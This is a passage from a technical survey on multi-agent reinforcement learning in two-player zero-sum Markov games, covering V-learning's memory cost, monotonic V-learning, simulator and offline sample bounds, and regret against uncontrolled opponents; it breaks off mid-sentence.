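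It also has to store the policies of all K episodes, since it may need any of them. According to Jin and colleagues, this takes HSAK numbers for the max-player. With 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions per player, V-learning's bound at ε = 0.1 is about 10¹⁰ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Storing all the policies would then take about 10¹⁴ numbers.

Storing only the changes to the policy makes the record smaller. Both algorithms change the policy only at the states they visit, one per step, so the changes take HAK numbers, or 10¹² in this example, plus a list of the episodes in which each visit took place. At four bytes per number, the policies alone still occupy 4 terabytes. A single Markov policy would take 10,000 numbers, or 40 kilobytes.

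Using the record is cheap by comparison, since each step of play requires only a lookup and two random draws.

### Monotonic V-learning

In the same paper, Jin and colleagues give a variant, monotonic V-learning, that produces one Markov policy per player. It runs like ordinary V-learning, except that V⁺ can only fall and V⁻ can only rise. If an update would raise V⁺ or lower V⁻, the learner keeps the old value for later targets.

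Suppose that V⁻ at some state last rose when training had visited the state t times. The max-player's output there is

μ̃ₕ(a | s) = Σᵢ αₜⁱ μₕ(a | s), with μₕ taken from the episode of visit i

This is a table of averaged probabilities, which can fail in general. One difference from the earlier failure is that each average here covers only visits to the state in question. In that example, one policy reached only x and the other only y, and each played well only at the state it reached. Averaging over all episodes included each policy's bad play at the state it never reached, which averaging over visits would have left out.

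That alone doesn't make the average safe. Suppose the lower estimate at a second-step state was 0.40 and then dropped to 0.30 because the max-player's recent policies there did worse. The estimates at step 1 still include targets based on 0.40. A certified policy can achieve those targets by replaying the older policies, but a Markov policy has only one set of probabilities for that state. If those probabilities guarantee only 0.30, the estimate at step 1 is higher than what the Markov policy guarantees.

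The monotone rule prevents this by keeping both the 0.40 and the average that justified it. The proof is again by backward induction. Assume that from step h + 1 onward, the output policy earns at least the final value of V⁻ₕ₊₁ in every state. Each target at step h used the value of V⁻ₕ₊₁ from some earlier episode, which can't exceed the final value. Replacing these earlier values with what the output policy earns therefore doesn't lower any target. The visits then have the same continuation and differ only in the max-player's probabilities at step h. The payoff is then linear in those probabilities, as in a matrix game, so averaging them is valid.

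Since V⁺ − V⁻ never increases, its final value is no larger than its average during training. The output policies therefore have the same guarantee as V-learning's certified policies, after a number of episodes of the same order.

### Why it needs a single game value

The monotone rule takes the best bound found for each player, even if the two bounds come from different times. This is safe in a zero-sum game because every equilibrium has the same value, V*, which lies below all the upper estimates and above all the lower ones. The Nash gap also separates into one part for each player, so the max-player's policy can come from one period of training and the min-player's from another.

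This can fail in games where the players' interests are not opposed. Suppose two players each choose between two actions. If both choose their first action, player 1 earns 1 and player 2 earns 1/2. If both choose their second, player 1 earns 1/2 and player 2 earns 1. If their choices differ, neither earns anything. Both matching pairs of actions are equilibria.

Suppose training spends time at each of the two equilibria. Player 1's best attainable payoff is lowest, at 1/2, while player 2 is choosing the second action, and player 2's is lowest while player 1 is choosing the first. The monotone rule would keep the policies from these two periods, so its output would pair player 1's first action with player 2's second. Both players would earn 0, and either could gain 1/2 by switching actions.

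### The coordination it costs

Ordinary V-learning lets each player train and play without communicating. Monotonic V-learning needs some coordination, because the right moment to freeze the max-player's average depends on V⁻, which the min-player keeps. The min-player's average likewise depends on V⁺. At the end of training, Jin and colleagues have the players tell each other when each estimate last changed. Each player sends one number per step and state, or 1,000 numbers for 10 steps and 100 states.

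A message at the end saves space in the finished policy but not during training. Until the message arrives, the max-player doesn't know which of its past averages it will need, so it has to keep the record. If it instead received a signal whenever V⁻ rises, it wouldn't need the record. It could maintain one running average of its policies per state and step, and save a copy at each signal.

The max-player would not need the signal if it knew B and the constants in the min-player's bonus. It could then compute V⁻ itself, because the update for V⁻ otherwise uses only rewards and states, which both players see.

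The same method appears to work for Nash Q-learning. The learner would also make V⁺ and V⁻ monotone, and would save the max-player's marginal of the CCE whenever V⁻ rises and the min-player's marginal whenever V⁺ falls. Every target would then use a bound no tighter than the final one, and the CCE condition would replace the bandit guarantee. The learner already computes both estimates, so it would need no messages and only two extra policy tables. The method may also repair the argument for ME-Nash-QL, whose proof doesn't establish that its current policies are safe. That algorithm's reference values would need their own analysis, though.

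### Output and memory compared

Li and colleagues list the memory requirements of most of these algorithms. The last column of the table gives the values for 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions per player at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The figure for monotonic V-learning includes only the finished policies, following Jin and colleagues.

| Algorithm | Output for each player | Numbers stored | In the example |
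|---|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB | One Markov policy | HS²AB | 10⁷ |
| Nash-VI | One Markov policy | HS²AB | 10⁷ |
| Nash Q-learning | Certified general policy | HSABK | 10¹⁶ |
| Q-learning of Feng and colleagues | Certified general policy | H²SA²B² | 10⁸ |
| ME-Nash-QL | One Markov policy, but with a gap in the proof | HSAB | 10⁵ |
| V-learning | Certified general policy | HS(A + B)K | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Monotonic V-learning | One Markov policy | HS(A + B) | 2 × 10⁴ |

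The entries that contain K assume that full tables are stored for every episode. Storing only the changes, and only each player's own half of the joint policy, would reduce them to about HK(A + B), or 2 × 10¹³ for Nash Q-learning and 2 × 10¹² for V-learning.

The version by Feng and colleagues also outputs a certified policy, but its entry doesn't contain K, probably because it changes a policy only at the end of a stage. The stages get longer, so their number grows only with the logarithm of K.

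Li and colleagues also mark the outputs of Nash Q-learning and V-learning as not "Nash", a label they reserve for independent policies. This is misleading for two-player zero-sum games. Each player draws at random in secret, so the certified policies depend on each other only through the history that both players see, and Bai and colleagues prove that the pair is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. The players need shared random draws only in games with more than two players or rewards that are not zero-sum, where V-learning's output is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

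## Sample counts with a simulator or a fixed dataset

Nash-VI, Nash Q-learning and Nash V-learning have to play whole episodes from the starting state. A simulator lets a learner sample any state directly, and Q-FTRL uses one to find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in Õ(H⁴S(A + B)/ε²) calls, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. A learner with a fixed dataset can't choose its samples, so whether it can find an equilibrium depends on which action pairs the data includes.

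### The plug-in method

The simplest way to use a simulator is to call it N times for each of the HSAB combinations of step, state and action pair. The learner estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies and solves the estimated game by backward induction. It needs no exploration bonuses because it samples every combination equally often.

Chen and colleagues state that this plug-in method works for any ε up to √H if N is at least H³/ε² multiplied by a constant and a logarithmic factor. The total is Õ(H⁴SAB/ε²) calls. The guarantee holds from every starting state.

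The H³ comes from adding up sampling errors over an episode. If the value of the next state has variance σ², its average over N samples has an error of about σ/√N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the errors over H steps sum to at most about √(H × (sum of the variances)/N). As in the analysis of Nash-VI, the variances sum to at most about H², so the total error is at most about √(H³/N). This bound falls to ε when N is about H³/ε².

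N depends on S only through the logarithm. The values at step h + 1 depend only on samples from later steps, so they are independent of the samples at step h. The learner therefore avoids the extra √S that VI-ULCB needs in its bonus. The estimated distributions can be very crude. With H = 10, ε = 1 and a logarithm of about 30, N is around 30,000, ignoring constants. In a game with a million states, each estimated distribution then gives positive probability to at most 3% of them. The method still works because it needs accurate averages of the next state's value, which require far fewer samples than accurate probabilities for every next state.

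Counted in single steps, Nash-VI has the same leading term, but for ε up to √H the plug-in method avoids Nash-VI's large second term.

The plug-in method samples without using the rewards, so one set of samples can be used for many games with the same transitions. Zhang and colleagues show that handling M reward functions increases the number of samples needed by a factor of only about log M. Their lower bound shows that the factor AB is unavoidable when the learner receives the reward only after sampling.

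### Discounted games

Zhang and colleagues analyze the plug-in method for discounted games, where 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. For example, when γ = 0.9, the discount weights add up to 10, so the total reward lies between 0 and 10, as in a ten-step game.

The formulas for the two kinds of game still differ by one factor of the horizon. In these discounted games the transition probabilities are the same at every step, so the learner estimates SAB distributions instead of the HSAB in an episodic game. A bound of SAB/((1 − γ)³ε²) calls therefore corresponds to H⁴SAB/ε² in an episodic game, since both equal about the cube of the horizon divided by ε² calls per distribution.

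Zhang and colleagues prove three bounds, each for ε up to 1/√(1 − γ) and up to logarithmic factors:

| Goal | Simulator calls |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium Q-values within ε | SAB/((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| ε-approximate equilibrium policies, any planning method | SAB/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) |
| ε-approximate equilibrium policies, smooth planning method | SAB/((1 − γ)³ε²) |

The bound with the fifth power comes from turning accurate Q-values into policies. As in episodic games, if the Q-values have an error of δ, each player can lose an amount of order δ at every step, which adds up to δ/(1 − γ). To keep the total below ε, δ must be about (1 − γ)ε, which multiplies the number of calls by 1/(1 − γ)², a factor of 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99.

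A learner can avoid this loss by using the equilibrium policies of the estimated game directly, but those policies depend on the data, which complicates the proof. In a discounted game, the same samples determine the estimated transitions out of a state at every visit, so the estimated value of the next state depends on the samples whose error the proof has to bound. Zhang and colleagues handle this dependence by comparing the estimated game with an auxiliary game in which play never leaves one chosen state once it reaches it. The samples taken at that state don't affect the auxiliary game, and the equilibrium values of the two games are close.

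Close values do not guarantee close policies, however, because a tiny change in one payoff can move a player entirely from one row to another, as in OMVI-SM. A smooth planning method prevents such jumps because its action probabilities change by at most a constant times the largest change in the equilibrium Q-values. One way to make planning smooth is to add a small reward for randomizing to each player's objective in every matrix game. The smoothness constant appears only inside the logarithm, so smoothness requires almost no extra samples.

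Zhang and colleagues leave open whether an arbitrary planning method could also achieve the third power, so the fifth power may be an artifact of the proof. The episodic theorem does not need a smooth planner, because each step has its own samples.

### How Q-FTRL samples

Q-FTRL, from Li and colleagues, replaces AB with A + B by letting each player sample its own actions against the other's current policy. It works through the steps in reverse order, from H to 1, and finishes each step before starting on the one before it. At each step it runs K rounds. In round k, the max-player does the following in every state s:

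1. For each of its own actions a, draw an action b from the min-player's current policy, call the simulator at (s, a, b), and record the sampled payoff q(a) = r + V⁺ₕ₊₁(s′).
2. Update the running average of each action: Q(a) ← (1 − αₖ) Q(a) + αₖ q(a).
3. Make the next policy μᵏ⁺¹(a | s) proportional to exp(ηₖ₊₁ Q(a)).

The min-player makes its own B calls per state, uses a lower estimate V⁻ and favors actions with low payoffs. After K rounds, the learner sets V⁺ₕ(s) to a weighted average of the payoffs that the max-player's policies earned in the samples, plus a bonus. It caps the result at H + 1 − h. The max-player's final policy at this step is the average of μ¹, …, μᴷ with the same weights.

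Each round takes S(A + B) calls. Li and colleagues prove that K needs to be of order H³/ε², up to logarithmic factors, which gives Õ(H⁴S(A + B)/ε²) calls over all H steps. With 100 actions per player, a round takes 200 calls per state, whereas sampling every action pair once would take 10,000.

Q-FTRL updates its policy with the same kind of exponential weighting that V-learning uses for its adversarial bandits. But Q-FTRL samples every action in every round, so it doesn't have to divide payoffs by action probabilities.

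### Why the sampling has to adapt

Sampling each row against a fixed opponent may not be enough to find an equilibrium policy, though it might seem to need fewer samples. In state y of the earlier two-step game, the payoffs are 1 and 0 in the first row and 0 and 1/3 in the second. Against a min-player who chooses columns uniformly, the rows average 1/2 and 1/6. A learner with only these averages would always choose the first row, which earns 0 if the opponent switches to the second column.

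In Q-FTRL, the opponent's policy changes during sampling. As the max-player shifts toward the first row, the min-player's samples now have lower losses in the second column, so the min-player shifts toward it. The first row's sampled payoffs then fall, and the max-player shifts back. The averaged policies approach the equilibrium probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 even if the individual policies keep changing.

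Sampling all action pairs equally would also give the right answer, but the number of samples would scale with AB. A single learner has only SA combinations of state and action per step, and Chen and colleagues note that sampling them almost uniformly is often sufficient.

### Bonuses based on variance

Q-FTRL uses bonuses to cover the players' regret, so that V⁺ is at least what the best fixed action would have earned on the sampled data. The proof bounds the sampling error separately. Because the learner has a simulator, it doesn't need bonuses for exploration.

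V-learning's regret analysis allows payoffs to vary from 0 to H at every step. Li and colleagues prove a sharper regret bound for follow-the-regularized-leader. After K rounds, the regret is of order √(v/K), up to logarithms and smaller terms, where v is the variance of the payoffs when the player draws an action from its current policy.

The bonus has a slightly different form, a weighted average over the rounds of

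(v + H)/√(KH)

times a constant and a power of a logarithm. It is large enough because √(vH) is at most (v + H)/2. It is also easier to add up over an episode, since it contains v itself and not its square root. The variances over H steps add up to at most about H², and so do the H copies of H. The bonuses therefore total about H²/√(KH) = √(H³/K), which falls to ε when K reaches H³/ε².

Q-FTRL also works backward through the steps, which avoids the factor of H that V-learning incurs by favoring recent visits. V⁺ₕ₊₁ is final before the first round at step h begins, so the weights only have to discount early rounds because the players' policies were still poor. This adds only a logarithmic factor.

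### What Q-FTRL achieves

The number of simulator calls matches the lower bound of order H⁴S·max(A, B)/ε² up to logarithmic factors, for every ε up to H and with no burn-in. Chen and colleagues still give this as the optimal rate for two-player zero-sum games in their November 2026 survey.

Each player outputs a single Markov policy. Averaging action probabilities is valid here, as in monotonic V-learning, because all K rounds at a step share the same continuation. The players can also run their halves separately. Each needs only the rewards and next states from its own calls, if the simulator draws the opponent's action from the opponent's current policy.

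In games of ordinary size, the logarithmic factors determine which method has the smaller bound. For 10 steps, 100 states, 10 actions per player and ε = 0.1, the bounds without logarithms are 10¹⁰ calls for the plug-in method and 2 × 10⁹ for Q-FTRL. But the Q-FTRL bound includes the fourth power of a logarithm, and the plug-in bound only the first. Both logarithms are between 30 and 40 here, so the full Q-FTRL bound is roughly 10,000 times the plug-in bound, ignoring constants. If both players have the same number of actions, Q-FTRL has the smaller bound only above about 200,000 actions each. The Q-FTRL theorem settles how the required number of calls scales, but it is not a reason to prefer Q-FTRL in a small game.

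### Where the method fails in episodic play

Q-FTRL can't run on ordinary episodes because it has to finish step h + 1 in every state before it starts step h. Without a simulator, the players can reach a state at step h + 1 only by playing through the first h steps, for which they haven't yet learned anything. Some states may come up very rarely under the policies they use.

Working on one step at a time would also waste data, because each episode produces H transitions and the learner could use only the one at the current step. Even in a game where play reaches all states equally often, the learner would need about H⁴S(A + B)/ε² episodes instead of H³S(A + B)/ε². V-learning updates all H steps in every episode, so it must use value estimates that are still changing.

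Another obstacle is that each round requires trying all of a player's actions in the same state against the same opponent policy. In episodic play, the learner can try only one action per visit to a state and may not return to that state for many episodes. Li and colleagues leave open whether their variance-based regret bound extends to learners who see the payoff of only one action. They also leave open the optimal rate for weaker simulators, such as those that can restart only from states the learner has already visited. The ME-Nash-QL paper lists reducing AB to A + B in episodic play as future work.

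### Why data on the equilibrium is not enough

In areas such as health care and driving, trying out new policies may be too slow, costly or dangerous, so the learner has to use records of past play. For a single learner, it is enough that the records include the states and actions of an optimal policy, because it can treat everything it hasn't seen as bad and still find a near-optimal policy.

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove that the corresponding condition fails in games. They compare two one-step games that differ in a single payoff:

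| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Second row | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

In game 1, the equilibrium is the first row and first column, with a value of 0.25. In game 2, it is the second row and second column, with a value of 0.75. Suppose the dataset contains every action pair except the second row with the first column. It then includes the equilibrium actions of both games, but no amount of such data is enough to tell the two games apart.

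Any output therefore has a Nash gap of at least 1/4 in at least one of the two games. Let p be the probability that the max-player chooses the second row, and q the probability that the min-player chooses the second column. In game 1, the max-player's shortfall is p/4 and the min-player's is at least q/4. In game 2, the shortfalls are at least (1 − p)/4 and (1 − q)/4. The two Nash gaps therefore add up to at least 1/2.

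### Unilateral coverage

The missing action pair matters because one player can reach it by deviating alone from equilibrium. In game 1, the max-player needs that pair's payoff to know that leaving the first row brings no gain. In game 2, the min-player needs it to know that leaving the second column brings no gain.

Cui and Du therefore require unilateral coverage. For some equilibrium (μ*, ν*), the dataset must include every combination of state, step and action pair that can occur when the max-player follows μ* or the min-player follows ν*, whatever the other player does. It doesn't have to include combinations that occur only when both players deviate.

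For example, suppose the first row has payoffs 0.5 and 0.75, the second row has 0.25 in the first column, and the bottom right payoff is missing. The first row and first column form an equilibrium whatever the missing payoff is, because the players reach that entry only if both deviate.

The amount of data this condition requires depends on the equilibrium. If each player has 100 actions in a state and the equilibrium uses one row and one column there, the dataset must include 199 of the 10,000 action pairs. If the equilibrium mixes over all rows or all columns, the dataset must include every pair.

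The counterexample shows that the condition can't be relaxed to allow even one missing deviation. Cui and Du point out that it is minimal only in this sense. A condition that is neither weaker nor stronger might also be sufficient.

### Pessimism for both players

Algorithms for fixed data replace the optimism of Nash-VI with pessimism. The max-player uses low estimates and avoids actions that could lead to outcomes the data doesn't cover.

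VI-LCB-Game, the algorithm in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, does this for discounted games. It estimates the transition probabilities from the dataset and then computes two tables:

Q⁻(s, a, b) = max{ r + γ Ê[V⁻(s′)] − β, 0 }

Q⁺(s, a, b) = min{ r + γ Ê[V⁺(s′)] + β, 1/(1 − γ) }

The penalty β is based on the estimated variance of the next state's value, and it shrinks with the number of times the pair appears in the data. V⁻ and V⁺ are the values of the matrix games in each state. The algorithm repeats each update until the table has nearly stopped changing. The max-player then plays its equilibrium strategy for Q⁻, and the min-player plays its equilibrium strategy for Q⁺. The two computations are independent, and each only requires solving zero-sum matrix games.

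In the earlier examples, pessimism without penalties on observed pairs sets the missing payoff to 0 in the lower table and 1 in the upper one. In the example with the bottom right payoff missing, both tables have their equilibrium at the first row and first column, so the players find the exact equilibrium. In Cui and Du's counterexample, the lower table is game 1 and the upper table is game 2. The max-player chooses the first row, which guarantees at least 0.25 in either game, and the min-player chooses the second column, which concedes at most 0.75. Both guarantees are correct, but the Nash gap is 0.5 in either game.

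Unilateral coverage makes the guarantees tight. The max-player could have chosen μ* in the lower table, so V⁻ is at least the value of μ* there against its worst opponent. When these two policies play each other, the table's errors are at most about twice the penalties. Only the min-player deviates, since the max-player follows μ*, so the data covers every pair that comes up and the penalties shrink as the dataset grows.

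### How many samples a fixed dataset needs

The number of samples needed from a fixed dataset depends on how often the data includes the state-action pairs that can be reached when one player deviates from equilibrium and the other does not. The concentrability coefficient C* is the largest ratio, over all pairs and all such deviations, of a pair's frequency under the deviation to its frequency in the dataset. If C* is 50, every pair appears in the data at least one fiftieth as often as under any of these deviations. If the data lacks a pair that some deviation reaches, C* is infinite.

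Cui and Du's algorithm for episodic games, pessimistic Nash value iteration, needs Õ(C*H³SAB/ε²) episodes. This rate applies only once the dataset has at least about C*H⁴SAB episodes. VI-LCB-Game needs

Õ(C*S(A + B)/((1 − γ)³ε²))

transitions, for every ε up to 1/(1 − γ). This replaces AB with A + B and removes the burn-in. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* also reports an independent algorithm by Cui and Du for episodic games, with a bound of C*H⁴S(A + B)/ε² episodes. It has the sum of the action counts too, but an extra factor of H.

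The product AB can become the sum A + B because, against a fixed μ*, a single column in each state minimizes the max-player's expected payoff in the lower table. The comparison with μ* needs only those columns, so play involves at most SA combinations of state and action pair, whereas a mixed opponent could produce SAB. The same argument for the min-player gives SB.

The A + B in this bound can be misleading, because C* also grows with the number of actions. A deviating player can put all its probability on any one action, while the dataset has to divide its samples among all of them, so C* is at least max(A, B). With 10 actions per player, C*S(A + B) is at least 200S, which is twice SAB.

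The theorem for VI-LCB-Game is sharper because it uses a clipped version of C* that is never larger. Clipping caps each deviation frequency at 1/(S(A + B)) before dividing, so the data doesn't need a large share of samples from a state just because play often goes there. The table below assumes that the equilibrium uses one action per player in each state. It leaves out the factor 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) and gives the totals for 100 states and 10 actions per player.

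| Dataset | Clipped coefficient | Bound | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All action pairs in all states, equally often | At most AB/(A + B) | SAB | 10,000 |
| Only one-sided deviations, equally often in all states | At most 1 | S(A + B) | 2,000 |

With evenly spread data, the bound matches that of the plug-in method with a simulator. Restricting the dataset to one-sided deviations improves the bound by a factor of five in this example, but collecting such a dataset deliberately requires knowing the equilibrium.

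A lower bound in the same paper matches the clipped bound up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can do substantially better on every game and dataset with a given coefficient. Both results assume that the transitions in the dataset are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, but successive moves from the same recorded game are not independent.

Someone with only the data can't calculate C*, because it depends on the unknown equilibrium, but the algorithm doesn't need to know it. As with Nash-VI, the difference between the algorithm's two value estimates, V⁺ − V⁻, is an upper bound on the Nash gap with high probability. A learner that knows the constants in the penalties can compute this bound from the dataset alone.

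## Learning when the opponent is not under the learner's control

A learner that controls only the max-player can bring its average reward up to the game value V* in a number of episodes polynomial in H, S and A, whatever the opponent does. Matching the best fixed policy in hindsight appears to take exponential computing time against some opponents, and it can take exponentially many episodes if the opponent's actions are hidden.

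### From two regret bounds to an equilibrium

A learner's external regret is the total reward of the best fixed policy in hindsight minus the learner's own total. For the two players,

Regret_max = max over μ of Σₖ V(μ, νᵏ) − Σₖ V(μᵏ, νᵏ)

Regret_min = Σₖ V(μᵏ, νᵏ) − min over ν of Σₖ V(μᵏ, ν)

When the two lines are added, the rewards that the players actually earned cancel, as they do in a matrix game. Let μ̄ and ν̄ be the mixtures in which each player secretly draws one past episode and follows its policy throughout. The total reward of a fixed μ against ν¹, …, νᴷ is K times its reward against ν̄, so

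Regret_max + Regret_min = K [ V(†, ν̄) − V(μ̄, †) ]

The bracketed term is the Nash gap of the two mixtures. If each player's external regret is at most 500 over 10,000 episodes, the gap is at most 0.1. The identity holds in games of any length, as long as the comparison includes policies with memory.

An algorithm that controls only one player must achieve low external regret against every possible opponent. Bai and colleagues give strong evidence that no algorithm can do this in polynomial time.

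### A best response that is hard to compute

If a single fixed opponent uses a Markov policy, finding a best response is an ordinary one-player problem, which efficient algorithms solve. If the opponent uses a general policy, the problem is at least as hard as learning parity with noise, even in a game with two states per step, two actions per player, and deterministic transitions and rewards.

In learning parity with noise, each example consists of a random string of n bits and a label. The label indicates whether the string has an odd number of ones in a fixed, secret subset T of the positions, but it is wrong with some probability α below 1/2. The task is to predict the correct labels of new strings.

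Without noise, each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination finds T from slightly more than n of them. Noise ruins this method because elimination adds equations together, which compounds their errors. If each label is wrong 10% of the time, the sum of 20 equations is right only about 50.6% of the time. Cryptographers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the noisy problem, and some encryption schemes rely on this conjecture.

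Bai and colleagues encode the problem in a game with H = n + 1 steps. The state is a single bit that starts at 0 and flips exactly when both players choose action 1. (Their printed transition table has two entries swapped, but the proof requires the rule given here.) At the last step, the max-player earns 1 if the min-player's action equals the bit.

The min-player draws a fresh example before each episode. It plays the n bits of the string in order and then plays the label. If the max-player chooses action 1 exactly at the steps in T, the bit flips once for every one in those positions, so it ends up equal to the correct label. Suppose that n = 3, T contains positions 1 and 3, and the string is 111:

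| Step | Min-player's action | Max-player's action | Bit afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The string has two ones in T, so the correct label is 0 and the min-player plays 0 at step 4 unless the label is wrong. With 10% noise, this max-player earns 0.9 on average. A max-player that uses any other subset earns 0.5, because two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings. More generally, a policy within ε of the best response predicts the correct label for all but a fraction ε/(1 − 2α) of strings. An algorithm that learns best responses quickly would therefore also learn parity with noise quickly.

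The equilibrium of this game is trivial because the min-player sees the bit before its last move and can always choose the other action, so V* is 0. The computation is hard only for a max-player trying to exploit an opponent that plays badly in a complicated way.

A learner with low external regret could do that, because against this opponent, a policy drawn at random from the learner's K past policies falls short of the best response by Regret_max/K on average. The opponent's policy in each episode is Markov, since its actions are a fixed list once it has drawn an example. Bai and colleagues credit the resulting hardness of achieving low external regret to earlier work by Radanovic and coauthors.

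This rules out one way of finding an equilibrium, but not self-play in general. V-learning runs bandit algorithms for both players, but each algorithm only has to keep regret low at one state and step, taking the later values as given.

### Enough data but not enough time

In the parity game, computing time limits the learner far more than data does. With n = 100 and 10% noise, a standard concentration bound shows that about 900 examples are enough for the correct subset to fit the labels better than every other subset with probability 99%. So about 900 episodes provide enough data to identify the correct subset, as long as the learner sees the opponent's actions. But there are about 10³⁰ subsets, and checking them all at a billion per second would take around 40 trillion years.

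Hidden actions create a shortage of data instead. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, study a max-player who sees the states and its own actions and rewards, but not what the opponent did. Such a learner can't estimate the transition probabilities even from unlimited data, because it doesn't know which action pair produced each transition. They prove that in some games with at most two states per step, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent, every algorithm has an external regret of at least order

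min( √(2ᴴK), K )

Regret therefore grows in proportion to K until the learner has played about 2ᴴ episodes, even with unlimited computing power. That is about a thousand episodes for a game with 10 steps and about a billion for one with 30.

The hard game works like a combination lock. In every episode, the opponent randomly picks which of the two states at each step is on the good path. A learner on the path stays on it only by choosing the right action, which depends on the current state and one bit of a fixed secret code. One wrong action takes the learner off the path for the rest of the episode, and only the end of the path gives the higher expected reward.

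Because the opponent picks the path afresh each time, the learner sees either next state with equal probability whether its action was right or wrong. Its only information about the code comes from the final reward, which depends on all H bits together. Finding the code is thus like finding the best of 2ᴴ actions in a bandit problem.

If the learner could see this opponent's actions, the learner could find its own first mistake, because the opponent has to send both of the learner's actions to the same next state off the path and never does so on the path. The learner could then correct the code one bit at a time.

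### Comparing with the game value

Because external regret is too hard to minimize in this setting, Tian and colleagues use a weaker measure, now called Nash-value regret, which sums V* − V(μᵏ, νᵏ) over episodes. It can't exceed external regret, because external regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy, and the equilibrium policy μ* is a fixed policy that earns at least V* against any opponent.

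The earlier examples showed that low Nash-value regret doesn't make the learner's policies hard to exploit, because the opponent may never take advantage of their faults. It does help if the opponent plays a best response to μᵏ in every episode. Each term of the regret sum is then V* − V(μᵏ, †), the max-player's shortfall, so the mixture of the learner's policies has a shortfall of at most the regret divided by K. A learner with low Nash-value regret against all opponents could therefore train a safe policy if it were given a best-responding opponent, but ordinary opponents don't play a best response in every episode.

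Tian and colleagues adapt V-learning to this setting, which is possible because the max-player's half of the algorithm never uses the opponent's actions. The adapted algorithm also needs no certified policy, so its memory doesn't grow with K. But V-learning's original weights on past visits give a useless bound. In Nash Q-learning and V-learning, each target influences later estimates with a total weight of 1 + 1/H. In self-play, the surplus of 1/H multiplies the shrinking gap between the upper and lower estimates. With an arbitrary opponent there is no matching lower estimate, so the surplus multiplies the whole value, which can be as large as H. The error can then be of order 1 at each step and H in each episode, which is as much as the learner could lose by earning nothing.

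The remedy is to put more weight on recent visits, using a step size of (GH + 1)/(GH + t) with G above 1. The surplus falls by a factor of G, but the estimates get noisier. Up to logarithms, the regret bound becomes

√(GH⁵SAK) + HK/G + H²S

The best choice of G makes the first two terms equal and gives a regret bound of Õ(H²(SA)^(1/3)K^(2/3)) once K is at least H³SA. The average regret therefore falls to ε after about H⁶SA/ε³ episodes.

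Tian and colleagues' V-learning bound doesn't depend on B, the number of opponent actions. When the learner does see the opponent's actions, they prove a bound of Õ(√(H⁵SABK)) for a version of Nash Q-learning, or about H⁵SAB/ε² episodes. The V-learning bound is smaller if B exceeds H/ε, which is 100 for H = 10 and ε = 0.1. B can easily be that large when the learner faces several opponents, since it can treat them as one opponent whose actions are the combinations of theirs.

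According to Yueh and colleagues, the rate is K^(2/3) here but √K for their posterior sampling method because the learner can observe different things in the two cases. Their explanation left open whether the slower rate is necessary when actions are hidden.

### A benchmark that depends on the opponent

V* is a low target against a weak opponent. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* introduces empirical Nash-value regret, which uses a higher benchmark, the value of a game in which the opponent, in each state, may use only the action distributions it used there during the K episodes. This value is defined by backward induction, like V*, except that the min-player chooses from this smaller set.

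In the earlier two-step game, suppose the min-player always chooses the first column at y and plays uniformly elsewhere. The benchmark is then 3/4, while V* is 3/8. A learner who earns 3/8 in every episode has no Nash-value regret but has an empirical Nash-value regret of 3/8 per episode. If the min-player instead chooses the first column at y in some episodes and the second column in others, the benchmark drops to 3/8, even if the switches follow a simple pattern. Empirical Nash-value regret is never smaller than Nash-value regret, and it equals external regret when the opponent never changes its Markov policy.

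The February 2026 paper proves a bound that, as a function of K, is the smaller of

√K + (CK)^(1/3) and √(LK)

up to logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the game. C measures how far the opponent's play strays from one fixed policy, added up over all steps and episodes, and L is one more than the number of times it switches policy. If the opponent never changes, C is 0 and the rate is √K. In the worst case, C is of order HK and the rate is K^(2/3). With a million episodes and C = 1,000, the term (CK)^(1/3) is only 1,000, no larger than √K.

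The learner doesn't need C or L as inputs. It runs epoch V-learning, the stage-based variant described earlier, and tracks an upper bound on its regret. When that bound passes a threshold, the opponent must have changed its play, so the learner restarts with different settings.

### Why epoch V-learning stops at K^(2/3)

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* that epoch V-learning can't achieve worst-case regret better than K^(2/3) if each epoch is longer than the last by a fixed factor. Their two-step example exploits the lag in the algorithm's value estimates.

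The learner has three actions at the first step. Two lead to a safe state and one to a risky state, and the learner has only one action in either state. The opponent gives the risky state a loss of 0 at first and a loss of 1 per visit from some episode on. The learner's estimate for the risky state stays at zero until the current epoch there ends. Until then, the bandit algorithm at the first step gets the same feedback and chooses the risky state as often as before. The safe state has zero loss, so V* is zero and each visit to the risky state after the switch adds 1 to the Nash-value regret.

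Shorter epochs would reduce the delay, but each restart discards what the learner has learned. In a companion example, the opponent never changes, but the losses are noisy and one of the three actions is worse than the others by about 1/(48K^(1/3)). A learner that restarts often never collects enough data in one epoch to identify the worse action.

If epochs have a typical length W, the delay costs about W and the repeated learning about K/√W. For a million episodes:

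| Epoch length W | Cost of delay | Cost of relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 |

The best length is K^(2/3), which makes both regret terms K^(2/3) up to constants. The proof shows an expected regret of at least K^(2/3)/192 for any fixed growth factor up to 1/2. This lower bound applies to one algorithm, and others could still do better.

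### The √K bound of November 2026

One algorithm does. Liu, Luo and colleagues achieve an empirical Nash-value regret of

Õ(H^(3/2) S √(AK))

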